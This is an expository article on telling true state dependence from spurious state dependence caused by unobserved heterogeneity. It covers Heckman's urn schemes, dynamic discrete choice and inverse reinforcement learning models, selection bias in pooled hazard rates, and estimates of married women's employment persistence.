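# Spurious state dependence from unmodeled differences between demonstrators

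## Two explanations for why the past predicts the present

In records that follow the same people over several years, past behavior predicts present behavior. People who had a job last year are more likely to have one this year than people who did not, and the same goes for buying a particular brand or being unemployed. Econometricians distinguish two explanations. Being in a state, or having made a choice, may change what a person does next. Or people may differ in lasting, unrecorded ways that affect which states they end up in. In the second case the state has no effect, but an analyst who treats everyone as alike will estimate one. Econometricians call that mistaken effect spurious state dependence.

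Researchers have long known this problem from studying accidents and unemployment. It also affects two families of methods that infer what people want from what they do. Dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models, from econometrics, recover rewards from sequences of choices by forward-looking people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), from machine learning, recovers a reward function, a numerical score for each action in each situation, from demonstrated behavior. In both, the mistaken effect can appear as a reward that depends on the state, even though no individual's reward does.

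Past behavior can predict present behavior very strongly. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) followed 198 married women in the United States who were aged 45 to 59 in 1968. Of the 101 who worked at some time in 1969, 88 worked again in 1970. Of the 97 who did not work in 1969, only 6 worked in 1970. A year of work may have given the first group skills and contacts that kept them employed. Alternatively, most of them may have always wanted to work, or always been able to earn a good wage, and working in 1969 may have made no difference.

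### True and spurious state dependence

In Heckman's definition, true state dependence means that experiencing an event changes a person's later behavior, so an otherwise identical person who had not experienced it would behave differently. The experience alters the person's preferences, or the prices or constraints that affect later choices. Spurious state dependence arises when people differ in unmeasured variables that affect their chance of experiencing the event but are not affected by it. If those variables persist and the analyst does not control for them, past experience predicts future experience only because it is a proxy for them.

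A person's type is a lasting trait that affects their choices and that the analyst does not observe. Variation in type across the people in a data set is called unobserved heterogeneity. Sorting occurs when people of different types end up in different states through their own choices.

True state dependence means that the same person would later behave differently without the experience, whatever the mechanism. It could arise from on-the-job training, a one-time cost of entering the labor force, or a taste for work that grows with working. Heckman also shows that people who plan perfectly can exhibit true state dependence, so evidence of it is not evidence of habit or shortsightedness.

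Which explanation is correct matters a good deal for policy. Heckman's example is a disagreement about unemployment in the 1970s. Phelps argued that short-term policies against unemployment also lower it in the long run, because they keep people from losing the work experience that makes them employable. Cripps and Tarling assumed instead that people differ in how often and how long they are unemployed, for reasons that measured variables do not fully capture, and that a past spell has no effect on later ones. If a government pays for a year of jobs, Phelps's account implies that some of the benefit will outlast the program, while Cripps and Tarling's implies that everyone will return to their usual rate of unemployment once the money stops. Both accounts fit the observation that people unemployed one year are often unemployed the next, so the government cannot judge from that observation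 alone whether the program is worth its cost.

### Four urns

Heckman explains the distinction with four schemes in which each person has an urn of red and black balls and draws one ball every period. A red ball means the event happens to that person in that period (for example, she works), and a black ball means it does not.

Suppose first that all the urns have identical contents and that everyone puts the ball back after each draw. Everyone then has the same chance of drawing red in every period, so past draws don't predict later ones and there is no state dependence of either kind. This scheme could have produced the employment figures above only by an unlikely coincidence.

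Now suppose the urns differ from person to person, with each ball still going back after the draw. In the simplest version, half the people own an urn with nine red balls in ten, and the other half own an urn with one red ball in ten. If a red ball stands for option 1, half the people choose option 1 with probability 0.9 each period and half with probability 0.1, whatever they chose before. Call this the two-type example. Someone who has just drawn red owns the mostly red urn with probability 0.9, so an observer who sees the red ball has good reason to expect another. All of this dependence is spurious, because the draws don't change the urns and the past is informative only in helping the observer guess which urn the person has.

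True state dependence requires that the draw change the urn. In Heckman's third scheme, everyone starts with the same contents, and drawing red adds more red balls while drawing black adds nothing. If the urn starts with one ball of each color and each red draw adds one red ball, a first red raises the chance of red in the next period from 1/2 to 2/3. A first black leaves it at 1/2. The same person would have faced different odds had the first ball been black, as the definition requires. Variants of the scheme represent different mechanisms. If work builds general skills, the extra red balls stay in the urn. If the skills are specific to one continuous spell of work, the person removes those balls at the first black draw. If entering the labor force has a fixed cost, only the first red draw in a run adds red balls, because people who are already working do not pay the cost again.

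In the fourth scheme, everyone again starts with the same urn contents. After each draw, the person replaces a random portion of the balls with random balls from a much larger urn. Some of the old balls remain, so past draws still carry information about the present contents, but older draws carry less. This dependence is also spurious, because the color drawn has no effect on what happens to the urn. Its source is a condition that drifts, such as the demands of an ailing parent, rather than a fixed type.

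A single equation covers all four. Let woman $i$ work in period $t$ whenever $V_{it}$, the gain in expected lifetime utility from working rather than not working, is positive. Leaving out measured variables such as education and children, a simplified version of Heckman's model is

$$V_{it} = c + \delta N_{it} + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $N_{it}$ is the number of earlier periods in which she worked and $\varepsilon_{it}$ collects everything the analyst does not observe. Identical urns correspond to $\delta = 0$ with $\varepsilon_{it}$ independent from one period to the next. Different urns also have $\delta = 0$, but now $\varepsilon_{it} = \phi_i + U_{it}$, where $\phi_i$ is the woman's type and $U_{it}$ is fresh noise. Urns that change with the draw have $\delta > 0$ and independent $\varepsilon_{it}$. Urns that drift have $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon_{it} = \rho\,\varepsilon_{i,t-1}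 + U_{it}$, so that each period's unobserved condition carries over in part to the next. Real populations may well mix these, and Heckman's own estimates for older married women do.

Even a long record cannot always distinguish urns that differ across people from urns that change with each draw. Suppose each person starts with one red and one black ball, and after each draw returns the ball and adds another of the same color. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of red and then black is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Now suppose the urns never change, but the share of red balls, $p$, varies across people, with every share between 0 and 1 equally common. The chance of two reds is the average of $p^2$, which is 1/3, and the chance of red and then black is the average of $p(1-p)$, which is 1/6. The probabilities also match for sequences of any length. Heckman gives the general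 result that when a draw of either color adds the same number of balls of that color, the sequences have the same probabilities as sequences from unchanging urns whose red shares follow a Beta distribution, a family that includes the uniform case above. No panel data (repeated observations of the same people) can then distinguish the two explanations. They can be distinguished if red and black draws add different numbers of balls, provided that nothing else alters the urns in the meantime.

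### People who look ahead

An urn model describes how often a person does something but not why. DDC and IRL explain why by modeling the person as weighing present against future rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures and sets out the framework they share, the Markov decision process.

Its parts are easiest to see in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which gave DDC much of its standard form. Rust modeled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine or replaced it. The state $s$ is the mileage since the last replacement, and the action $a$ is to keep or to replace. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the negative of that month's cost, which rises with mileage if he keeps the engine and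 includes the price of a new one if he replaces it. The transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of each possible mileage $s'$ next month, and replacing the engine resets the mileage to zero. The discount factor $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one month away relative to the same reward today.

The long-run worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

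$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s').$$

If this were everything, Zurcher would replace every engine at the same mileage. In fact the mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300. Rust therefore added to the reward of each action a shock that Zurcher sees and the analyst does not, such as a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly. Zurcher picks the action with the largest sum of $Q(s,a)$ and shock. When the shocks are independent across actions and follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, the probability that a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ has a simple form, the softmax rule:

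$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}.$$

This is the conditional choice probability, the probability of an action given the state the analyst observes. The scale of the shocks is $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks toward zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and as $\sigma$ grows, the actions become closer to equally likely. With two actions and $\sigma = 1$, a person chooses the better one nine times in ten when its $Q$ is higher by $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

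The value of a state is what the person can expect from the best action there before seeing the shocks. For shocks with mean zero it equals

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\left\{\left[r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) V(s')\right]/\sigma\right\}.$$

This is the soft Bellman equation, called "soft" because the logarithm of summed exponentials is a smoothed version of the maximum. $V$ appears on both sides, but one can solve for it by guessing $V$, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Because $\beta$ is below 1, the guesses converge to the only solution.

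IRL reached the same formulas by another road. Maximum causal entropy IRL starts from summary statistics of the demonstrations, the discounted totals of chosen features of the states and actions. Among all policies that match those totals it selects the most random one, measuring randomness by entropy. An equivalent description has the person choose probabilities $q_a$ over actions and earn a bonus for spreading them out. With $\sigma = 1$, the person in state $s$ maximizes

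$$\sum_a q_a\, Q(s,a) - \sum_a q_a \log q_a$$

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero makes $\log q_a$ equal to $Q(s,a)$ plus a constant, which is the softmax rule again, and the maximum is $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, the same smoothed maximum as before. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, turns this into a theorem. With mean-zero Gumbel shocks of unit scale on one side and an entropy bonus of weight one on the other, the same reward, discount factor and transition probabilities give the same $Q$ and the same choice probabilities.

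DDC still explains random-looking behavior as a response to circumstances the analyst cannot see, while IRL assumes the person randomizes on purpose, a motive that Rawat and Rust find hard to justify in economic terms. We cannot tell from records of states and actions which explanation is right, so van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, treat the two as one model and develop a single statistical theory for both. In practice, analysts infer a reward $r$ from observed choice probabilities, but they must restrict $r$ further because many rewards produce the same behavior.

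### What the state has to contain

Both versions assume that the state contains everything persistent that affects choice. Rust called this assumption conditional independence, meaning that once the analyst knows the current state, last period's shock carries no further information about this period's. In Heckman's equation, this means that $\varepsilon_{it}$ is independent over time and there is no $\phi_i$ term. Rust considered the assumption strong but adopted it because it made the model possible to compute. In IRL, the randomization is drawn anew at every step, and the usual setup, which Kang spells out, assumes that all the data come from a single expert policy.

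This framework can represent true state dependence because an action changes the state, and the state changes later choices. For example, replacing an engine resets the mileage. Rust identified this effect with Heckman's concept of state dependence. The framework represents a person's type only if the analyst includes it in the state.

Rust found an early sign in his own data that conditional independence can fail. He added the previous month's decision to the variables that explain the current one; its coefficient should be zero if the assumption holds. For a group of similar buses from 1975, the test found no strong evidence against zero (p = 0.15). When he pooled that group with three others, the test rejected zero (p ≈ 0.000004). Rust suggested that lasting differences between buses might be responsible, and that splitting the fleet into more uniform groups would reduce the problem. His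 explanation is plausible but not established, since drifting conditions or a direct effect of the last decision could also make the test reject.

Zurcher was one man making decisions about a few models of bus. Data sets of human behavior usually pool many people, whose lasting differences are likely to be larger and harder to record than those between buses. If the state omits those differences, a reward estimate from the pooled data might reflect some average of what the people want, or it might assign the state a value that none of them places on it.

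## Why exit rates seem to fall with time when no one's does

This problem is simplest when the state is how long a person has been in a situation. The longer people have been unemployed, the smaller the share of them who find work in the following month. Being unemployed may itself hurt a person's chances, for instance because employers grow wary of long gaps. But sorting would make the share fall even if nobody's chances changed, because people with good chances would find jobs early, and those with poor chances would make up more and more of the people still looking.

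### Hazards and survivors

Call the time between entering a state and leaving it a spell. Let $G(t)$ be the probability that a spell has ended by time $t$, and $g(t)$ the corresponding density. The survivor function $S(t) = 1 - G(t)$ is the probability that the spell lasts beyond $t$. The hazard is the rate of leaving at $t$ among those who have not yet left:

$$h(t) = \frac{g(t)}{S(t)}.$$

In discrete time, the hazard is the probability of leaving the state in a given period, given that the person was still in it at the start of that period. In continuous time, the hazard $h$ determines the survivor function $S(t) = \exp\{-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\}$. Duration dependence is any change in the hazard with time spent in the state, negative if the hazard falls and positive if it rises.

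*Duration Models* (Van den Berg, 2000) explains that economists build duration models around the hazard, or exit rate, because their theories are about that rate. In the standard model of job search, offers arrive at random at a constant rate, and an unemployed worker accepts any wage above a fixed minimum. The hazard is the arrival rate times the probability that an offer beats the minimum, so it stays constant throughout the search. If the worker gradually lowers the minimum, the hazard rises. An economist who sees a falling hazard may therefore infer that offers are arriving less often.

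### A group whose exit rate falls

Suppose 10,000 people become unemployed at the same time. Half leave unemployment with probability 0.5 each period and half with probability 0.1, and these probabilities never change. The expected numbers are as follows.

| Period | Fast leavers present | Slow leavers present | Number leaving | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0.300 |
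| 2 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 1,700 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 4,050 | 1,030 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 625 | 3,645 | 677 | 0.159 |

By the tenth period, fast leavers are about half a percent of those remaining, and the pooled hazard is 0.102, approaching the slow leavers' hazard of 0.1. An analyst who treats everyone as alike would wrongly conclude that three periods without work reduce a person's initial chance of leaving by nearly half, when each person's chance stays the same throughout.

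### Why the bias is always downward

Van den Berg credits Lancaster (1979) with first pointing out this effect and Heckman and Singer (1984) with extending it. Heckman's *Multistate Duration Models* (2023) states it as a proposition: "Uncontrolled unobservables bias estimated hazards towards negative duration dependence." The proof uses only calculus and one standard inequality.

Let $\theta$ be a person's type and $\mu(\theta)$ the distribution of types among people entering the state. Each type has its own hazard $h(t|\theta)$, survivor function $S(t|\theta)$ and density $g(t|\theta)$. Any measured variables, such as education, are held at the same values throughout. The pooled hazard is the overall density of exits divided by the overall share still present:

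$$h(t) = \frac{\int g(t|\theta)\,d\mu(\theta)}{\int S(t|\theta)\,d\mu(\theta)}.$$

To differentiate this, note that the slope of $S$ is $-g$. Since $g = hS$, the slope of $g$ is $S\,\partial h/\partial t - g^2/S$. The quotient rule then gives, leaving out the arguments on the right-hand side,

$$\frac{dh(t)}{dt} = \frac{\int S\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial t}\,d\mu}{\int S\,d\mu} + \frac{\left[\int g\,d\mu\right]^2 - \int \frac{g^2}{S}\,d\mu \int S\,d\mu}{\left[\int S\,d\mu\right]^2}.$$

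The first term is the average slope of the individual hazards, with each type weighted by how many of its members are still present. The second, the selection term, arises because the mix of types changes as people leave.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $(\int ab)^2 \le \int a^2 \int b^2$ for any two functions $a$ and $b$. Setting $a = g/\sqrt{S}$ and $b = \sqrt{S}$ gives

$$\left[\int g\,d\mu\right]^2 \le \int \frac{g^2}{S}\,d\mu \int S\,d\mu,$$

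so the selection term is never positive. It equals zero only if $a$ is proportional to $b$ across types, which requires $g/S$, the hazard, to be the same for everyone still present.

The selection term also has a simple interpretation. Write $E_t$ and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ for the mean and variance among the people still present at $t$. Then $\int g\,d\mu / \int S\,d\mu$ is the mean hazard in that group, and $\int (g^2/S)\,d\mu / \int S\,d\mu$ is the mean squared hazard. The formula becomes

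$$\frac{dh(t)}{dt} = E_t\!\left[\frac{\partial h(t|\theta)}{\partial t}\right] - \mathrm{Var}_t\left[h(t|\theta)\right],$$

which is how Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, write it. If every individual hazard is constant, the first term disappears and the slope of the pooled hazard is exactly minus the variance of the hazards among those who remain.

In discrete periods with constant individual hazards, the pooled hazard $h_t$ changes by $-\mathrm{Var}_t/(1-h_t)$ from one period to the next. In the example above, equal numbers of people have hazards of 0.5 and 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.04, so the pooled hazard drops by 0.04/0.7, or about 0.057, from 0.300 to 0.243. Later drops are smaller because the people who remain are increasingly alike.

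Sorting also distorts the estimated effects of measured variables, even when those variables are unrelated to type at the start. Suppose a training course doubles everyone's hazard. The fast leavers among the trained go especially quickly, so after a few months the remaining trained people include a smaller share of fast leavers than the remaining untrained people. Comparing the two groups' hazards at that point understates the course's effect. Van den Berg shows that if some people have very high hazards to begin with, the observed hazard of the trained group can drop below that of the untrained group for a time.

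### A continuous range of types

Real populations probably contain more than two types. A common model gives each person the hazard $z\,\mu(t)$, where $\mu(t)$ is now a baseline hazard that everyone shares and $z$ is a fixed personal multiplier. Demographers, who developed the model to study deaths, call $z$ frailty. They often assume that $z$ among people entering the state follows a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance $\gamma$.

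Let $H(t) = \int_0^t \mu(u)\,du$ be the accumulated baseline hazard. A person with frailty $z$ is still present at $t$ with probability $e^{-zH(t)}$. Averaging over the gamma distribution gives an overall survivor function of $[1+\gamma H(t)]^{-1/\gamma}$. The pooled hazard is minus the slope of its logarithm:

$$h(t) = \frac{\mu(t)}{1 + \gamma H(t)}.$$

With a constant baseline, the pooled hazard is $\mu/(1+\gamma\mu t)$. If $\mu$ is 0.3 a month and $\gamma$ is 1, it falls from 0.3 to 0.15 after about 3.3 months and to 0.1 after about 6.7, although each person's hazard stays constant. It approaches zero, rather than settling at 0.1 as in the two-type case, because a gamma population includes people whose hazards are arbitrarily close to zero.

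Researchers have mostly chosen the gamma distribution because it keeps the algebra simple. Van den Berg also reports a theoretical argument for it, from work with Abbring. If types vary continuously down to zero, under mild conditions the distribution of types among people who remain for a long time, whatever its initial shape, approaches a gamma distribution after rescaling. The argument fails if there are only a few distinct types.

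If people's constant hazards instead follow a positive stable distribution, the pooled hazard is proportional to $t^{\alpha-1}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The Weibull model, a standard choice for identical people whose hazard falls over time, has a hazard of the same form. As with Heckman's urns, the same data can therefore arise whether or not any individual's hazard falls.

### Other patterns that selection produces

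In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) collected examples of how much the pooled hazard can differ from individual hazards, nearly all with just two groups. In their first example, the rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release. Each person may become less likely to reoffend, or there may be two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant hazard. If the incorrigible are 80 percent of those released and have a hazard of 0.06 per period, against 0.01 for the reformed, the pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.037 after 25 periods and 0.014 after 75.

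Divorce rates tend to rise in the first years of marriage and then fall. This can happen even if no marriage goes through a dangerous phase and then becomes safer. Vaupel and Yashin obtain the same pattern from a population in which 5 percent of couples never divorce and the rest face a hazard that rises steadily for as long as they are married. The pooled rate rises while most of the vulnerable couples are still together, and falls once the couples who never divorce make up much of those still married.

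Selection can also reverse a comparison between populations. In an example from Vaupel and Yashin, two populations are each 70 percent frail at birth. Robust people have the same death rates in both, but frail people in the disadvantaged population die at four times the rate of frail people in the other. With the parameters Vaupel and Yashin chose, the disadvantaged population starts with a death rate more than three times as high. From about age 76, its death rate is lower because nearly all its frail members have died.

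Lower death rates at one age can make death rates at a later age look worse for a similar reason. In another of their examples, halving everyone's death rate before age 24 raises the observed death rate just after 24 by about 11 percent. Nobody's own risk at that age has changed, but more of the frail people have survived to reach it.

Randomized trials can have these problems too, because randomization gives the treated and untreated groups the same mix of types only at the start. Suppose a treatment lowers the death rate of frail patients by a fixed amount and does nothing for robust ones. As the frail die off in both groups, the difference between the groups' death rates shrinks toward zero, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the treatment wears off. Now suppose instead that all patients have the same death rate when untreated, but only some respond to the treatment. Responders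 make up a growing share of the treated group because they survive longer there, so the difference in death rates grows and the treatment seems to become more effective with time.

The results change again if people can move from one type to another. Vaupel and Yashin describe a population in which healthy people die at a constant rate $\mu_1$ and become frail at rate $\lambda$, and frail people die at a higher rate $\mu_2$ and never recover. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\mu_2 - \mu_1$, the pooled death rate approaches $\mu_1 + \lambda$, which does not depend on $\mu_2$. A lower death rate among the frail leaves more of them alive, and in the long run the two effects cancel. In one example they cite, halving $\mu_2$ barely changes the pooled rate, while halving $\lambda$ reduces it by 30 percent. An official who looked only at the pooled rate would see little benefit from treating the frail,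 even though treatment kept them alive longer.

### When individual hazards rise

The proposition gives only the direction of the bias, so the pooled hazard need not fall. If individual hazards rise quickly enough to outweigh the variance term, the pooled hazard rises too, but more slowly. In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, everyone's risk of death grows by about 4 percent a year, which makes it 20 times higher after 75 years, while the pooled death rate becomes only about six times higher. An analyst would correctly find positive duration dependence but badly underestimate it.

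Under gamma frailty, if the baseline hazard grows exponentially at rate $b$, the formula above implies that the pooled hazard levels off at $b/\gamma$. With two types, the path of the pooled hazard depends on their proportions. *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics* considers two groups aged 80 whose death rates both keep rising, with the frail group's rate starting at twice that of the robust group. If half the population is frail at 80, the rise in the pooled death rate slows at older ages. If 88 percent are frail, the pooled rate reaches a plateau, and if 98 percent are frail, it declines.

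Even two groups can produce a pooled hazard whose acceleration weakens more than once. Wrigley-Field (2014), in *What Death Reveals about Life*, simulated populations from age 50 in which both groups' death rates grow exponentially at the same rate. In one population, the frail have five times the death rate of the robust and make up 75 percent of people at age 50. The acceleration of the pooled death rate increases until age 68, when 66 percent of survivors are still frail. It then weakens, and from 75 to 84 the curve becomes less steep each year. The acceleration later strengthens again, starts to weaken a second time at 91, and starts to strengthen for the last time at 94, when only 0.2 percent of survivors are frail.

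The variance term explains why. If a share $\pi$ of the group is frail, the variance of the hazards is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the square of the gap between the two death rates. Since $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest when half the group is frail, the downward pull strengthens as the frail share falls toward one half and can ease once the share is well below that. But the gap between the death rates keeps growing with age, and it can become large enough that the last few frail people slow the curve again.

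Wrigley-Field kept 1,151 simulated populations whose overall death rates resembled those of real European cohorts. In about a third of them, the rise in the death rate with age slowed twice. The usual way to date a slowdown is to fit a logistic curve, which allows for only one. In the simulated populations that had a slowdown, the fitted curves placed it 28 years too late on average. They also showed slowdowns in populations that had none.

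Gamma frailty also rules out a second slowdown, so an analyst who assumes it has excluded some of these curves before looking at the data. Economists had the same problem with unemployment spells, where estimates were very sensitive to the assumed distribution of types. Singer and Heckman (1984) addressed this in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models* with an estimator that does not fix the distribution's shape in advance.

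## How differences between people look like the effect of past choices

People make many choices repeatedly, such as whether to work this year or which brand to buy this week. In these cases, the state is the person's previous choice. Sorting occurs here too, because people who usually choose an option are overrepresented among those who chose it last time. The size of the false effect of past choices depends on how much people differ.

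Suppose that half of all married women work in any given year. Heckman and Willis (1975), in *A Beta-Logistic Model for the Analysis of Sequential Labor Force Participation*, use an example from Ben-Porath to show that very different populations can produce this figure. Every woman might have an even chance of working each year, or half the women might always work and the other half never. Knowing whether a woman worked last year doesn't help predict whether she works this year in the first population, but it predicts this perfectly in the second, even though past work doesn't affect anyone's behavior in either.

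### The size of the false effect

Real populations lie somewhere between these extremes. Let each person choose option 1 with a fixed probability $p$ every period, whatever they chose before, and let $p$ vary across people with mean $m$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. The chance that a randomly selected person chooses option 1 twice in a row is the average of $p^2$, which equals $m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$. Dividing by $m$, the chance of choosing it the first time, gives the pooled probability of choosing 1 after a 1:

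$$P(1\,|\,1) = \frac{E[p^2]}{m} = m + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m}.$$

The same steps for people who chose option 0 the first time give

$$P(1\,|\,0) = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{1-m} = m - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{1-m}.$$

The difference between the two is

$$P(1\,|\,1) - P(1\,|\,0) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}.$$

This is zero if everyone has the same $p$. It is one if every $p$ is either 0 or 1, because the variance of $p$ then takes its largest possible value, $m(1-m)$. It is the share of the total variation in choices that comes from differences between people. It is also the slope in a linear regression of this period's choice on the last one. An analyst who ran that regression on pooled data would therefore report it as the effect of having chosen option 1.

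The derivation also holds when the two periods are not adjacent. If types never change, a single choice from ten years ago predicts today's choice exactly as well as a single choice from last year does.

### The two-type example

In the two-type example, $p$ is 0.9 for half the people and 0.1 for the rest. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so the formula gives a difference of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. This is the difference between the pooled probability of choosing 1 after a 1, which is 0.82, and after a 0, which is 0.18.

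Analysts usually fit a logit model to choices between two options. Bartolucci and Nigro, in *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence*, describe the standard dynamic version. Without measured variables, it is

$$\log \frac{P(y_{it}=1)}{P(y_{it}=0)} = \alpha_i + \gamma\, y_{i,t-1},$$

where $y_{it}$ is person $i$'s choice in period $t$, $\alpha_i$ is the person's type and $\gamma$ is the effect of the previous choice. In the two-type example, $\alpha_i$ is about 2.2 for half the people and −2.2 for the other half, and $\gamma$ is zero. An analyst who gives everyone the same $\alpha$ will instead estimate

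$$\gamma = \log\frac{0.82}{0.18} - \log\frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx 3.03.$$

On this estimate, choosing option 1 once multiplies the odds of choosing it again by about 21. In fact it does nothing to them.

Adding more history does not solve the problem. If the analyst includes the last two choices, the probability of choosing 1 is 0.89 after 1,1 but only 0.50 after 0,1, so the older choice seems to have an effect too. With three choices, the probability is 0.90 after 1,1,1 and 0.82 after 0,1,1. However many past choices the analyst includes, adding one more will still help to predict the next choice, so people will seem to have longer and longer memories.

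This happens because each choice is evidence of the person's type. Every 1 multiplies the odds that someone belongs to the 0.9 group by nine, and every 0 divides them by nine. Old choices count as much as recent ones, so the sequences 1,0 and 0,1 lead to the same prediction. Tests based on the order of choices use this property.

An analyst who includes only the last choice will also overestimate how often people switch. With pooled probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, the analyst would expect 45 percent of people to make the same choice in five consecutive periods, but 59 percent do. The error grows with the length of the forecast. Among people who choose option 1 today, the analyst would expect 55 percent to choose it five periods from now, but the true figure is still 82 percent.

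### Fixed types and married women's work

Heckman and Willis built a model of married women's employment in which all the persistence comes from fixed differences between the women. Their data, from the University of Michigan's Panel Study of Income Dynamics, covered 1,583 white women who stayed married to the same man from 1967 to 1971. In the model, each woman has a constant probability of working in any year. Among women with the same education, children, family income and other measured characteristics, these probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The variance formula then simplifies to $1/(a+b+1)$.

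For a woman with average measured characteristics, the estimates were $a = 0.232$ and $b = 0.294$. These imply that 44 percent of such women work in a given year, and that the pooled probability of working is about 0.81 after a year of work and 0.15 after a year without work. Because both parameters are below one, the distribution is U-shaped, so most women have a probability near zero or one. Measured characteristics accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in these probabilities.

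The model predicted that 66 percent of the women would work in all five years or in none of them, close to the 62 percent in the sample. Because its types are fixed, it also predicted that women who worked in 1967 would be as likely to work in 1971 as in 1968, with about 82 percent working in each year. But 86 percent of them worked in 1968 and only 74 percent in 1971. A model without types, in which only the previous year's work matters, would have predicted a fall to 65 percent by 1971.

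Since the true figure lay between the two predictions, Heckman and Willis concluded that women differed in lasting ways and that working also had some effect on whether they worked later. They suggested that this effect comes from the one-time costs of taking a job, such as the cost of finding one. The figures would also fit if women's circumstances drifted over time and working had no effect.

### Heckman's estimates

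Heckman's 1981 study allowed for all three possibilities. It used the same survey and followed 332 women aged 30 to 44 in 1968, as well as the 198 older women. A woman counted as working in a year if she did any paid work that year. Over the three years used for estimation, 1968 to 1970, five in six of the older women and three in four of the younger ones worked either in all three years or in none.

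The model adds measured variables to the equation for $V_{it}$ given with the urns, and it counts past work only in the years the sample covers. The unobserved part, $\varepsilon_{it}$, is normally distributed, which makes this a probit model. The measured variables include each woman's education, her children, the rest of her family's income, and local and national unemployment. Heckman also included an estimate of her work experience before 1968, because the survey did not cover the start of her working life.

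Heckman allowed for unobserved factors that persist from year to year by calculating the probability of each woman's whole three-year work pattern. An analyst who instead assumes that these factors are independent across years will attribute to past work all the persistence that the measured variables don't explain.

The estimated effect of one more year of recent work depends heavily on this assumption:

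| Assumption about the unobserved part | Women aged 45–59 | Women aged 30–44 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from year to year | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Correlated, in any pattern | 0.136 | 0.366 (unstable) |
| Correlated, but drifting over time | 0.273 | 0.116 |

The coefficients are in units of one standard deviation of the unobserved part. For an older woman who would otherwise have an even chance of working, a coefficient of 1.46 implies that one more year of work raises that chance to 93 percent, while 0.136 implies a rise to only 55 percent. Heckman describes the larger coefficient as a tenfold overstatement. The overstatement is about fivefold compared with the model Heckman preferred, which has drifting conditions and implies a rise to 61 percent.

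Exaggerating the effect of past work also distorted the other estimates. For the older women, the coefficient on national unemployment was −1.30 in the model without unobserved heterogeneity and −0.098 in the most general one. By contrast, the model without heterogeneity underestimated the effect of children. Women with more children had usually worked less in earlier years, so the model attributed part of the children's effect to work history.

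### Predicting later work patterns

Heckman then used the estimates for the older women to predict their work patterns in 1971, 1972 and 1973, years he had left out of the estimation. The table groups the eight possible patterns into three categories.

| | Worked all three years | Worked in none | Changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 76 | 96 | 26 |
| Drifting conditions and an effect of past work | 62 | 94 | 42 |
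| Fixed types, no effect of recent work | 35 | 140 | 23 |
| Effect of past work, no unobserved heterogeneity | 2 | 145 | 51 |
| No effect of recent work, no unobserved heterogeneity | 37 | 36 | 125 |

Both models without unobserved heterogeneity predicted far too much switching. Adding past work reduced the predicted number of switchers from 125 to 51, still about twice the true number, much as in the two-type example. But it made the overall fit far worse, because the model predicted that only two women would work in all three years when 76 did. Using past work as a rough proxy for type was therefore worse here than using no proxy. The inflated unemployment coefficient probably contributed to the poor fit. The national unemployment rate for men aged 35 to 44 rose from 1.4 percent in 1968 to 2.9 percent in 1971, and a coefficient of −1.30 implies that this rise would drive many women out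 of work.

The model with drifting conditions had the best overall fit. The fixed-type model fitted worse because it predicted too many women who never worked and too few who always did. In the table, however, the fixed-type model was closer on turnover. It predicted 23 switchers and the drifting model predicted 42, when there were 26, although Heckman writes that the drifting model predicted turnover better.

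### Evidence of true dependence

Allowing for heterogeneity did not remove the effect of past work entirely. Among the older women, neither estimate (0.136 or 0.273) differs significantly from zero, judging by its standard error. Heckman put more weight on likelihood ratio tests, which compare how well a model fits with and without the variable. These tests rejected a zero effect at the 10 percent level, and at the 5 percent level if the variance of the unobserved part is the same every year. The data were consistent with a constant variance, so there is some, though not strong, evidence of true state dependence.

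Heckman found no such evidence for the younger women. The preferred estimate of 0.116 was about as large as its standard error, and dropping past work from the model barely changed the fit. This conclusion depends on assuming that conditions drift in a particular way. Without that assumption, the estimate was 0.366 and statistically significant, but Heckman distrusted it because the computation was numerically unstable.

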